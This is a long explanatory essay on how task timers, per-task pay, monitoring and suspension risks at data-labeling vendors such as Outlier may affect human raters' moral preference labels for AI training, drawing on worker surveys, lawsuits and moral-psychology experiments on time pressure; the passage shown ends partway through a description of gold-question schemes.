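Clubic doesn't specify whether the lower rate applies to the whole task or only to the extra minutes. A rater who finishes in 20 minutes earns $6.67. If she needs 30 minutes and only the last ten are paid at half the rate, she earns $8.33, so the extra care still brings in a little money. If the whole half hour is paid at $10 an hour, she earns $5, less than if she had finished in 20 minutes, and she would have to work 40 minutes in total to earn $6.67 again.

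A former Outlier worker described harsher terms to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. On some projects, tasks were supposed to take five minutes on average, though one could involve reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. On others, each task had a maximum time, such as one hour, after which it expired and the worker received nothing. On another project, the worker had two hours to provoke an AI into misbehaving and would lose the pay for both hours if it didn't.

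Steve McKinney, a former worker, makes similar claims in *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a class action he filed in California in December 2024. He alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or deny pay when a project ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The tasks included evaluating answers to prompts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reports that he also alleges workers had too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence. These questions have moral content, but drafting a response is a different task from choosing between two responses.

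Scale denies liability in the case. When it rejected a set of privacy complaints about Outlier in October 2026, it said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task and that the rates reflect skills, location and project details (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). This may well be true, but it doesn't address what happens when a task runs over its allotted time. A rater who knows she will get $20 an hour may still find, halfway through a long pair of answers, that 20 minutes won't be enough.

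Time limits may also tighten over the life of a project. Infobae, summarising Julián Posada's essay, cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms. Nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay.

### How much time is left after reading

A rater who reads 240 words a minute, the pace used earlier for the debt question, needs 4 minutes and 10 seconds to read two 500-word answers once. The husband's 60-word message takes another 15 seconds. A five-minute limit then leaves 35 seconds to think about the wife, compare the two answers and enter a choice.

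Bonuses can also imply a time limit. Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews with workers cited by Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying the platform for the Paris research collective DiPLab (The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*). A rater who worked all 24 hours without a break would have 7 minutes and 12 seconds per task, or 4 minutes and 48 seconds with eight hours of sleep.

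The table shows how much time a rater would have left for the debt question, under these figures, after reading the husband's message and both answers once. Reading them takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds if each answer has 250 words, and 4 minutes and 25 seconds if each has 500.

| Time per task | Where the figure comes from | Left with 250-word answers | Left with 500-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
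| 4 min 48 s | Outlier's bonus, with eight hours of sleep | 2 min 28 s | 23 s |
| 5 min | Fact-checking at Digitive; some Outlier projects | 2 min 40 s | 35 s |
| 7 min 12 s | Outlier's bonus, without sleep | 4 min 52 s | 2 min 47 s |
| 20 min | Outlier's limit as Clubic describes it | 17 min 40 s | 15 min 35 s |

These results combine figures from different projects, and the answer lengths are assumptions. None of the workers quoted above says she had to compare two 500-word answers in five minutes. Le Bonniec doesn't specify what the 200 tasks were. They can't all have needed the full 20 minutes, because 200 such tasks would take almost 67 hours. They may have been much shorter than the debt question.

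The last row also suggests that not every time limit is a problem. Twenty minutes is enough to read both answers, reread the difficult parts and think. But a rater may not use all that time, especially if she can earn more by moving on. She can also use up the 20 minutes quickly if she must check facts, score several qualities and write a justification as well.

### Rates, bonuses and unpaid hours

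Hourly pay varies widely, partly by profession and country. The rates below come from different kinds of sources, so they aren't strictly comparable. An advertised maximum may be well above what most people earn.

| Work | Hourly rate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors evaluating AI answers on Outlier | up to $180 | Advertised | Infobae |
| Outlier tasks, as promised to recruits | $25–40 | Alleged in a lawsuit | Virginia Lawyers Weekly |
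| Outlier tasks with a 20-minute limit | $20 | Press report | Clubic |
| Google raters at GlobalLogic in the US | $16–21 | Press report | Futurism |
| US data workers of all kinds | $15 (median) | Survey | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania on Outlier | up to $12.50 | Advertised | Infobae |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines on Outlier | up to $7.50 | Advertised | Infobae |

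The highest advertised rate is 24 times the lowest, but the gap reflects differences in both qualifications and location. A doctor's higher rate doesn't mean that her labels contain more moral thought. If she and a lower-paid rater are each paid a fixed price per task, though, she gives up more money for every minute she spends rereading.

An hourly wage can also work much like piecework. Two Telus workers in the survey earned $14 an hour. If a Telus task counts for five minutes no matter how long it takes, as their colleague described, it pays $1.17. The rater is then in effect paid per task, even if her contract states an hourly wage. An hourly wage with no penalty for slow work would remove most of the pressure to work fast. It therefore matters whether a vendor that pays by the hour pays for all the time worked or only for a fixed time per task.

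Many raters aren't paid while they wait for tasks. Among the survey's respondents, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% reported being paid when no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower the hourly rate to $11.76. AlgorithmWatch cites a worse ratio on one platform, 7.8 unpaid hours to 14.8 paid ones, so about a third of the time is unpaid.

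Unpaid waiting makes it harder for a rater to spend extra time on a task once one appears. Le Bonniec disputes the idea that Outlier's freelancers choose their hours: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Not all of them were preference raters, but losing $5 would probably matter to a worker in that position.

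Outlier reportedly pays a bonus of 50 cents to $1 per task if a worker completes exactly 200 tasks. The bonus probably matters more toward the end of the day, because someone who has finished 190 tasks can earn the full $100 to $200 by completing ten more (assuming Outlier pays nothing to those who fall just short).

### Monitoring, quality scores and suspension

Vendors collect a lot of information about how raters work. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session.

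Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential information and ensure accurate payment, and that workers had consented. A spokesperson added that on some projects a different tool logs workers' time and screen activity, but only if they agree to it and start it themselves.

Outlier's own terms describe that second tool, so it isn't in dispute. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026; roughly, "They train artificial intelligence, but someone is watching them too") summarises the screen-monitoring terms that Outlier published in August 2026. On selected projects, the platform expects to take a screenshot about once a minute and may sometimes record video. The terms limit this to active work sessions with screen sharing enabled. McKinney had already alleged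 that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers.

These records could help someone assess the labels. A screenshot every minute would show whether the rater ever scrolled to the end of answer B. But there is no public evidence that developers receive such records with the labels, and a rater who knows that software is monitoring her has one more thing to think about while she decides about the debt.

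Raters are often unsure what the people monitoring their work want. Only 14% of respondents in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey felt that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described getting almost no training and being expected to reach 97% accuracy, based on documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers they had to rate every day. A Telus worker said his employer checked workers weekly with quality-control tasks. A former Outlier worker complained that projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective", and that a reviewer without expertise in business had marked down their work on that subject.

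An accuracy rate of 97% makes sense only if someone has set the right answers in advance, as with gold questions. The survey doesn't establish whether GlobalLogic's target covered moral questions like the one about the debt.

Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of that group received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months for "violating community guidelines", received what looked like an automated reply from support, and got back in only after a friendly manager intervened. According to Infobae, Outlier's terms allow it to delay payments during an investigation and to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Raters who fear these penalties may try to avoid attracting attention, whether or not anyone would punish them for a particular choice.

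### The state of the lawsuits

Of the suits, McKinney's matters most for time limits, but it won't produce a court finding on them if the settlement goes through. Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and unreimbursed expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Up to about $4.2 million would go to lawyers, leaving roughly $8.3 million before administrative costs.

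The settlement covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents workers in similar cases, so it has an interest in presenting the settlement as a warning to employers. The court provisionally approved the deal and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026. Infobae reports that the judge hadn't ruled as of November 17. The class includes people who labeled images as well as people who rated chatbots, so the $12.5 million can't be used to estimate how many preference raters lost pay.

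Other cases add less about time. Gazetteer SF reported that in May 2025 another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale and HireArt for wage theft on the same day that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale. The closure is weak evidence in Scale's favour, because an agency can end an investigation for many reasons. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* describes a further suit, which alleges psychological harm from violent and sexual material in AI training tasks. Scale disputes the suit and says that safety work sometimes requires sensitive content.

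The plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor*, a case in Texas, accuse Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. They allege that Mercor sets workers' rates, controls their hours, watches their screens with a program called Insightful and has deducted hours before paying them. Mercor has asked for individual arbitration. The court ruled on Mercor's motions on November 12, 2026, but the text of the ruling wasn't public four days later. Mercor's clients, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, aren't parties to the case.

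The disputes at GlobalLogic concern whether raters can safely complain. In February 2025, GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after a task lead on a team of Google "super-raters" circulated a union survey on pay and working conditions. Fortune (2025) reports that a labour complaint followed the same month, alleging that the company had illegally silenced workers. The task lead said that people who pushed for better conditions faced intimidation or dismissal. Later that year, Google's contractors laid off more than 200 people who worked on its AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic. Goreja writes that many of the workers link the layoffs to their complaints, but that remains an allegation.

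### Raters with hourly pay and better terms

Some people who train AI models work under much better conditions. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, and that their work is often for clients like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentions professionals who earn hundreds of dollars an hour through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing.

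These raters may have all the time they need. If Mercor pays a lawyer for every hour and doesn't hold her to an expected time, she loses no pay by reading the husband's message twice. Deductions from recorded hours, as alleged in *White*, would bring back some of the pressure. But nobody has shown that such deductions are typical, and it would be unfair to apply the worst reports from Outlier to everyone in the trade.

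Better terms may also go mostly to people whose work has little moral content. In the tasks Posada describes, cardiologists invent complex heart cases, review AI-written reports and rank the system's answers. A developer has an obvious reason to pay well for this work, since few people can do it. Almost anyone can have an opinion about a secret credit card, so a vendor has less reason to offer $180 an hour for one. This is a guess about incentives, not a finding from the reporting. Highly qualified workers also don't always get different work. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, apart from one task, experts did the same work as everyone else.

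### How many moral comparisons are affected

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how many moral comparisons raters make under tight time limits, because developers publish none of the necessary figures for their current models: how many comparisons they collect, what share of them depend on a moral question, and how many of those come from projects where slow work costs the rater money.

It is usually impossible to find out which vendor produced the labels. Dias reports that large technology companies usually don't name the data work companies they rely on, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose. SOMO identified at least 30 platforms that serve Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but its list doesn't show which projects involved preference labels. Workers often can't supply this information, because many have signed nondisclosure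 agreements and some never learn who the client is.

The number could be small if developers send sensitive comparisons to better-paid teams, use AI judges for most of them, or set generous limits where the answers are long. It could also be large if moral questions are mixed in with ordinary requests for advice, without being flagged, and the vendor bases its time estimate on the ordinary ones. A rater given the debt question would then get the same few minutes as a rater comparing two recipes for lentil soup.

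For a particular dataset, the developer could settle much of this without a new study. Its contract with the vendor should specify how it pays for tasks, and the vendor's records should show the expected time, the actual time on each comparison, and how many tasks raters skipped. The developer would still have to identify the moral comparisons, but it already has the text of every prompt.

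## What a time limit does to a moral judgment

A task timer can harm a moral label by cutting short the rater's reading, her thinking, or both. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect on thinking. They give people a short moral dilemma, hurry some of them, and compare the verdicts. On average, hurried people answer much like everyone else, but their verdicts on particular dilemmas can shift by ten percentage points or more, in either direction.

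### What the dual-process model predicts

Many of these experiments test a theory by Joshua Greene, whose trolley studies Singer uses against moral intuitions. Greene's *dual-process model* distinguishes fast, effortless, unconscious mental processes (Type 1) from slower, effortful, conscious ones (Type 2). Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, explains that the model links each type to a different kind of verdict. Type 1 processes typically lead to deontological judgments, which people most naturally justify by rights and duties. Type 2 processes typically lead to consequentialist judgments, which people justify by weighing costs and benefits impartially. (Most of the experiments call these "utilitarian".)

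On this view, the thought of pushing a stranger off a footbridge sets off a strong Type 1 reaction, which slower thinking rarely overrides. Throwing a switch to divert the trolley sets off a weak reaction or none, so more people accept the one death that saves five. The model therefore predicts fewer utilitarian judgments from people with less time, especially in cases like the footbridge.

If Haidt is right, however, that reasoning mostly rationalises a verdict people have already reached, extra time should make little difference. The psychologists Gürçay and Baron think both responses come to mind at once and compete, so the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma.

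None of this clearly predicts how a time limit would affect answers to the question about the hidden credit card debt, because a rater could defend either answer by rights or by consequences. She could support answer A by citing the wife's right not to be deceived or the harm a secret debt does to a marriage, and answer B by citing the husband's right to privacy or the quarrel it avoids. For someone assessing labels, how many hurried raters would have chosen differently with more time matters more than whether hurry makes people more utilitarian.

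### Trolley cases under time pressure

An early experiment fitted Greene's model well. In 2011, Suter and Hertwig tested 67 students, some under time pressure and some after an enforced delay. They then told another 80 students, who had no time limit, either to answer quickly or to deliberate. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the quick groups gave more deontological answers in dilemmas like the footbridge but not in less personal ones. Both samples were small. With about 33 people in each group, the gap on a single yes-or-no question would have to be about 24 percentage points to be statistically significant.

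Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, while the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering and then had no time limit. In each of four dilemmas, participants said whether it was "morally right" to sacrifice one person to save more. Two of the dilemmas were the switch and the footbridge. In the others, a night watchman could divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one, and a passenger could throw a dying man out of an overloaded lifeboat.

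| Dilemma | Called the sacrifice right, within 35 seconds | Called the sacrifice right, after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference isn't statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction. With a reported p-value of 0.103, the data are compatible with anything from about one point fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure to about seven points more. The footbridge result is harder to dismiss as chance, and it is the opposite of what Suter and Hertwig found.

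The 35-second limit may have affected reading more than thinking. The English text of the footbridge dilemma has about 120 words, which takes 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A hurried participant reading at that pace had five seconds left to decide. But someone in the delay group could also answer five seconds after reading, so the two groups may not have differed much in how long they thought. The researchers used a puzzle about drawing jellybeans from a bowl to check that time pressure makes people less careful, but the limit for that puzzle was seven seconds. Some hurried participants may simply have misread the footbridge case, a problem Rehren raises for time-pressure studies in general.

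Another way to block slow thinking is to keep the mind busy, which psychologists call *cognitive load*. In a second experiment, Tinghög and colleagues tested 311 Swedish students, some of whom did a tiring attention task or had to remember seven-digit numbers. These students gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the rest. This time the difference was in the direction Greene predicts, but again it was not statistically significant. Greene's load experiment, with 82 people, found no change in verdicts, although utilitarian answers took about three quarters of a second longer under load.

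Rehren pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, in which researchers encouraged or hindered reflection through methods such as time limits, delays, memory tasks, stress and instructions. The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). If half of the people who answer quickly accept the sacrifice, an effect of this size would mean that about 53% of those who reflect accept it. The 33 results from time limits and delays showed no significant effect on their own.

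Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Small published studies with results against Greene's model are suspiciously rare, which suggests that some were never published. One standard correction for the missing studies brings the estimate to −0.02. Another brings it to −0.11 but tends to overcorrect. Rehren also considers whether the manipulations failed to change how people think. Studies that checked their manipulation and reported that it worked had a slightly larger effect, 0.11, but the difference from the other studies wasn't significant.

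A pooled effect near zero suggests that time pressure has little effect on average, but a reward model learns from particular prompts. If time pressure raises support for the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma and lowers it in the lifeboat dilemma, the changes partly cancel in the average, but a model trained on those labels would still learn the shift in each case. About 81% of the variation in Rehren's data was between results from the same study, so details such as the choice of dilemma may matter a lot.

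### Studies with a five-second limit

Time made more difference in Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people looked at pictures of a driverless car that had to kill either its passengers or some pedestrians, and picked the outcome they found more appropriate. Each person made 84 choices. Some people had less than five seconds per choice and others had up to 60. Hurried people who viewed the scene as observers sacrificed the pedestrians in 38.8% of choices, compared with 49.6% for people with more time. When people imagined themselves as passengers, the gap shrank to three percentage points.

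Overall, the short limit multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 0.71. In a reward model, a change of that size would shift the score gap between two answers by ln(0.71), or −0.34. If 70% of unhurried raters preferred an answer, about 62% of hurried raters would, which is a noticeable drop but not enough to reverse a clear majority. The content of the picture affected the odds far more than the time limit did. Four passengers instead of one multiplied the odds by 4.59, and a pedestrian crossing at a red light multiplied them by 3.63.

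The estimate is probably less precise than it looks. Frank and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.79 from 10,752 choices, but only 128 people made those choices. If each person's choices resemble one another and the analysis didn't allow for that, the interval should be wider.

Their online experiments found larger effects that deserve less trust. In one, people with a five-second limit sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and people with 30 seconds did so 36.5% of the time. The software let participants run over the limit, so the researchers excluded anyone in the hurried group who took too long, as well as anyone in the slower group who answered within seven seconds. This removed 198 of 807 participants and left a comparison between people who answered fast and people who chose to answer slowly. The two groups may have held different views to begin with.

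Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 Japanese female undergraduates three times whether one should pull a lever to divert a train from five people to one. An experimenter read the case aloud, and the students then had five seconds to tick one of six answers, ranging from "absolutely" not to "absolutely" yes. They answered again without a time limit, and a third time after discussing the case for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The share in favour of pulling the lever fell from 52.9% under the time limit to 43.7% without it, and to 37.0% after discussion.

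Greene's model predicts the opposite. The students' questionnaire answers suggest another explanation. Students who were less willing to take responsibility for harming the one person were also less likely to support pulling the lever, and this unwillingness grew over the session. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity didn't consistently predict their verdicts. Extra time may therefore have let them think about blame. A rater who fears suspension could likewise use extra time to work out which answer is safer for her.

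The experiment can't isolate the effect of time. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without the discussion. Between the first two answers, the students also rated statements, including one about not wanting to be responsible for harming someone. Reading that statement could have given them the idea.

### Punishing and helping in a hurry

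Trolley cases ask for a verdict on someone's death, which few raters ever have to give. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, studied a more ordinary moral response, the willingness to punish someone who has treated you unfairly. Participants played 20 rounds of a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate, and a player who refuses can profit at a cooperating partner's expense. After each round they could spend a few cents of their own to take ten times as much from the partner. The researchers call it *moral punishment* when a player who cooperated punishes a partner who didn't. (The partners were computer programs, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

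In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit reduced moral punishment. It also increased punishment of partners who had cooperated, and a general tendency to punish no matter what the partner had done. Punishments therefore depended less on the partner's behavior when people were hurried, even though the median punishment decision was only about a second faster with the limit (2.4 seconds) than without it (3.5 seconds).

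This pattern is more worrying for labels than a uniform shift would be. If a hurried rater's choice depends less on how each answer would affect the wife, it may depend more on something irrelevant, such as which answer has the tidier list. This is only an analogy, because deciding to spend money in a game differs from judging two texts. The measured effects were also small.

A second experiment, with 508 people, imposed a 30-second pause before the punishment decision and asked participants to think it over, which increased moral punishment. The third experiment, with 527 people, gave everyone the pause but told some to think about fairness and others about their own profit. The profit group used less moral punishment than the fairness group. So the effect of a pause depends on what people think about during it, and a rater paid per comparison is likely to think about her earnings.

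Time pressure doesn't always make people behave worse. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, gave 150 people at a Chinese university 30 everyday dilemmas in which someone is in danger and the participant is busy with an important task. Participants read each scenario at their own pace, then had unlimited time, 3 seconds or 1.9 seconds to choose whether to help. Both limits increased the share who chose to help, though nobody had to give up a real task to do so. When Tinghög and colleagues asked people to keep a small sum or give it to charity, those limited to seven seconds gave it away in 44.1% of choices, compared with 46.3% for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant.

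### Asking the same person twice

Most of these experiments compare different groups of people, so they can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose 60 of 100 hurried raters choose A. With more time, 15 of them switch to B, and 15 of the other 40 switch to A. The share for A is 60% both times, although 30 people changed their minds. A reward model fitted to either set of choices would learn roughly the same score gap. But someone checking whether each label records a considered judgment would have to conclude that 30 of the first 100 did not.

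The *two-response design* detects such changes. A participant answers a problem as fast as possible, then answers it again with no time limit. To keep slow thinking out of the first answer, researchers often combine a deadline with a memory task. In *Adieu Bias*, which uses the design for reasoning problems, participants memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, answer the problem within three seconds, and then pick the pattern out of four options. The instructions also help, as in *Reasoning about climate change*, which told participants to give "the very first answer that comes to mind" and, the second time, to reflect for as long as they wanted.

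Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, applied the design to moral dilemmas. In more than 70% of the cases where people settled on a utilitarian answer after deliberating, they had already given that answer under pressure, so most hadn't needed slow thinking to overcome a deontological first reaction. This figure covers only answers that ended up utilitarian, so it isn't the share of all answers that stayed the same. A substantial minority of those utilitarian answers, up to three in ten, came from a change of mind.

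The design may also understate how much people's answers would differ if they had started with more time, because people who have just committed to an answer may stick with it to look consistent. However, Hashimoto's students also answered the same question repeatedly, and at least 11 of the 119 changed their answers after the first round.

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, also report evidence that people who give the deontological answer grasp the utilitarian consideration intuitively. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that his theory needs revision and that trolley-type dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mainly from evidence on patients with brain damage, that distinct emotional and rational processes produce the conflict.

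If the considerations on both sides of a dilemma come to mind quickly, a slow answer may only mean that they were evenly matched. Tinghög and colleagues describe research by Baron and others in which utilitarian answers took longer in the footbridge dilemma, where few people give them, but not in dilemmas that split people evenly. A review of 26 experiments found that response time didn't reliably predict which kind of answer someone gave.

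### Whether reflection changes the verdict

People with more time don't necessarily use it to reflect, so some researchers have asked them to. In *On Second Thought* (2022), Kneer, Colaço and colleagues tested a common defence of philosophical intuitions, which holds that only carefully considered ones count. Across five studies with more than 1,800 participants, people prompted to reflect carefully made the same judgments about philosophical cases as people under ordinary survey conditions.

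This is good evidence that a general instruction to think carefully won't change much. It is weaker evidence about reflection itself, because being told to reflect is different from hearing a new argument or learning a new fact. The ordinary survey participants weren't rushed, so the studies compare normal conditions with careful ones and don't test hurried raters.

More specific instructions seem to have a larger effect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices responded more strongly to whether an action broke a moral norm than people who relied on intuition. Their sensitivity to consequences didn't change, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, which fits poorly with a theory that ties reflection to cost-benefit reasoning.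 The group that thought about reasons initially appeared to take a little longer, but when the researchers excluded 11 outliers, the time difference disappeared and the effect on judgments remained. People can therefore judge differently without spending measurably more time, if they use that time to think about something else. Like Philippsen's third experiment, this suggests that a longer time limit alone is a rather imprecise way to change moral judgments.

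A verdict that survives reflection may still depend on something irrelevant. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the largest study in Rehren's collection, with 2,686 participants. They told some people to consider each scenario carefully and made them wait before answering. Verdicts still depended on the order in which people had seen the scenarios, and professional philosophers were affected too. Seeing the switch scenario before the footbridge scenario gives no one a better reason to push the stranger, so at least some of these verdicts must reflect the order and not the case.

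A rater's choice between A and B could have the same problem. If she prefers whichever answer she reads first, she may still prefer it after ten minutes of thought and defend it sincerely. A developer who gave her those ten minutes and found that she stood by her label would know that she wasn't guessing, but not that she was right, since the man who believes that his wife has no business knowing about his money would also stand by his view.

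### When the clock also limits reading

The experiments with the shortest deadlines mostly excluded reading from the time limit. Hashimoto's students had heard the case before their five seconds began. Zhang and Huang's participants started the timed part after they finished reading, and Frank's looked at pictures whose elements they already knew. A rater's timer usually runs while she reads, and she has much more to read than these participants did.

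Suppose an annotator has two minutes to read a husband's 60-word message and two answers of 250 words each. At 240 words a minute, she reads the message, all of answer A, and the first 170 words of answer B, so she misses B's closing line in favour of honesty. If she skims instead, she will probably notice B's tidy list but may miss that its items are ways for him to deceive his wife. Either way, even if she judges what she read well, her label would be unreliable because the dataset attaches it to the full answers.

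Trolley experiments also give people two options that differ in one obvious way, who dies, so people need little time to see what is at stake. Answers A and B differ in their advice, but also in length, layout, tone and perhaps accuracy. A labeler reading two pages of advice also has to find the moral difference, and none of the experiments above measures how a deadline affects that search.

The evidence is fairly reassuring, but only for raters who had time to read and understand both answers. Most people seem to reach the same verdict on a simple dilemma at first as they would with more time, and the better-controlled studies found average shifts between almost nothing and about ten percentage points. Critics who assume that every fast moral label is distorted are probably wrong.

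The two problems also need different remedies. If raters decide too fast after reading, a developer has to get them to think about the right things, and extra time alone may not do that. Shorter answers, or a time limit that starts only after the rater has finished reading, would help raters who can't finish reading, even if they deliberated no longer than before.

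## What pay and checking do to a moral judgment

A rater without a time limit still has a reason to hurry if she earns a fixed amount per comparison. Suppose the vendor pays $2 a task. If she spends three minutes on the question about the hidden debt, she earns $40 an hour. If she spends eight, because she rereads answer B and tries to imagine how the wife would see it, she earns $15 an hour. At her faster pace she could have made another $3.33 in those five extra minutes, so that is roughly what it cost her to think it over. (The figures are illustrative, but any fixed price per task has the same effect.)

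Per-item pay also affects who answers the hard questions. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for companies that buy training data, warns that raters paid a fixed price per task will look for short, easy tasks and skip the others. Mercor has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hourly labour, but the incentive is easy to see. A rater who finds the debt question difficult loses money by staying with it, while someone who finds it obvious can answer in a minute. If raters are free to skip, the question's labels will come disproportionately from people who saw no difficulty in it.

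### Whether more money buys better work

Raising pay per task, the simplest remedy, led people to do more work but not better work in two Mechanical Turk experiments that Mason and Watts reported in 2009. They attribute this to anchoring: people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. However, a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. Both tasks, putting traffic photographs in order and finding words in a puzzle, had right answers.

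*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports a similar result for performance-based rewards. The size of the reward alone changed neither quality nor effort. But when people did two tasks of the same type in a row, quality and effort rose if the second reward was larger and fell if it was smaller. A vendor that cuts its rates halfway through a project may therefore do more damage than one that pays a low rate throughout.

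*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested pay and instructions together. In the study, 307 people labeled 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. One group got detailed rules: no steps, doorsteps of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on every ramp. Another got an incomplete version of the rules, and a third got only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Some people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

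People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with the incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the general standard. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points overall, although people who could earn it took 27% longer per image (3.14 seconds instead of 2.47).

The experiment gave the rules part of their advantage, because one of the researchers had set the correct labels by applying them. Someone who worked from the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and would lose a point even if that judgment was correct. The accuracy figures measure how closely people matched the person who wrote the rules, which is useful if the client wants that match.

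A larger study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), found that a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and half of them could win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. On average such a bonus is worth 7.5 pence per person, on top of a £1.95 fee, so this is weak evidence about larger bonuses. The difficulty of the task may also have limited how much a bonus could help. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

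Another result from this study is probably more relevant to moral labels. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong. A rating form could have the same effect if it required a written explanation only from raters who call an answer harmful. Raters would earn the same for either verdict, but calling an answer harmful would take more work.

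These experiments all measure quality against a correct answer, so they can't show whether better pay would improve a judgment about the debt. They do suggest that a bonus can get people to slow down, and that a higher piece rate may only produce more work of the same quality.

They also give no reason to think that poorly paid raters have poor moral judgment. A rater who has juggled credit card debt herself may understand both the husband's shame and the risk to his wife better than a lawyer who earns ten times as much. The problem with a low piece rate is that raters earn less when they take time to think, and that loss is hardest to bear for people who need every dollar.

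Raters paid by the hour don't lose pay by taking longer, but they can be slow without thinking. In the emissions study, time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. Mercor concedes that hourly workers have no incentive to be efficient. One of its remedies is to cap the paid time per task, which it admits discourages people from taking on complex tasks. Raters who need longer than the cap are in effect working against a task timer again, because they aren't paid for the extra time.

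Some people also don't want to reflect more, even when they are allowed to. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators considered how their identities and memories shaped their judgments. Some revised their judgments as a result, while others participated less because of the mental and emotional demands.

### How gold questions and bonuses work

A client can't observe how hard a rater tries, so it has to infer her effort from some of her answers. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues propose for preference labels, this takes four steps:

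1. A reward model estimates, for each unlabeled pair, how likely people are to prefer the first answer. The client selects the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%, usually a few dozen and at most about a hundred. Experts can screen this selection further.
2. The client mixes these gold questions in with ordinary comparisons. They have the same format, so the rater can't easily tell which ones count.
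3. From her answers to the gold questions, the client estimates her effort.
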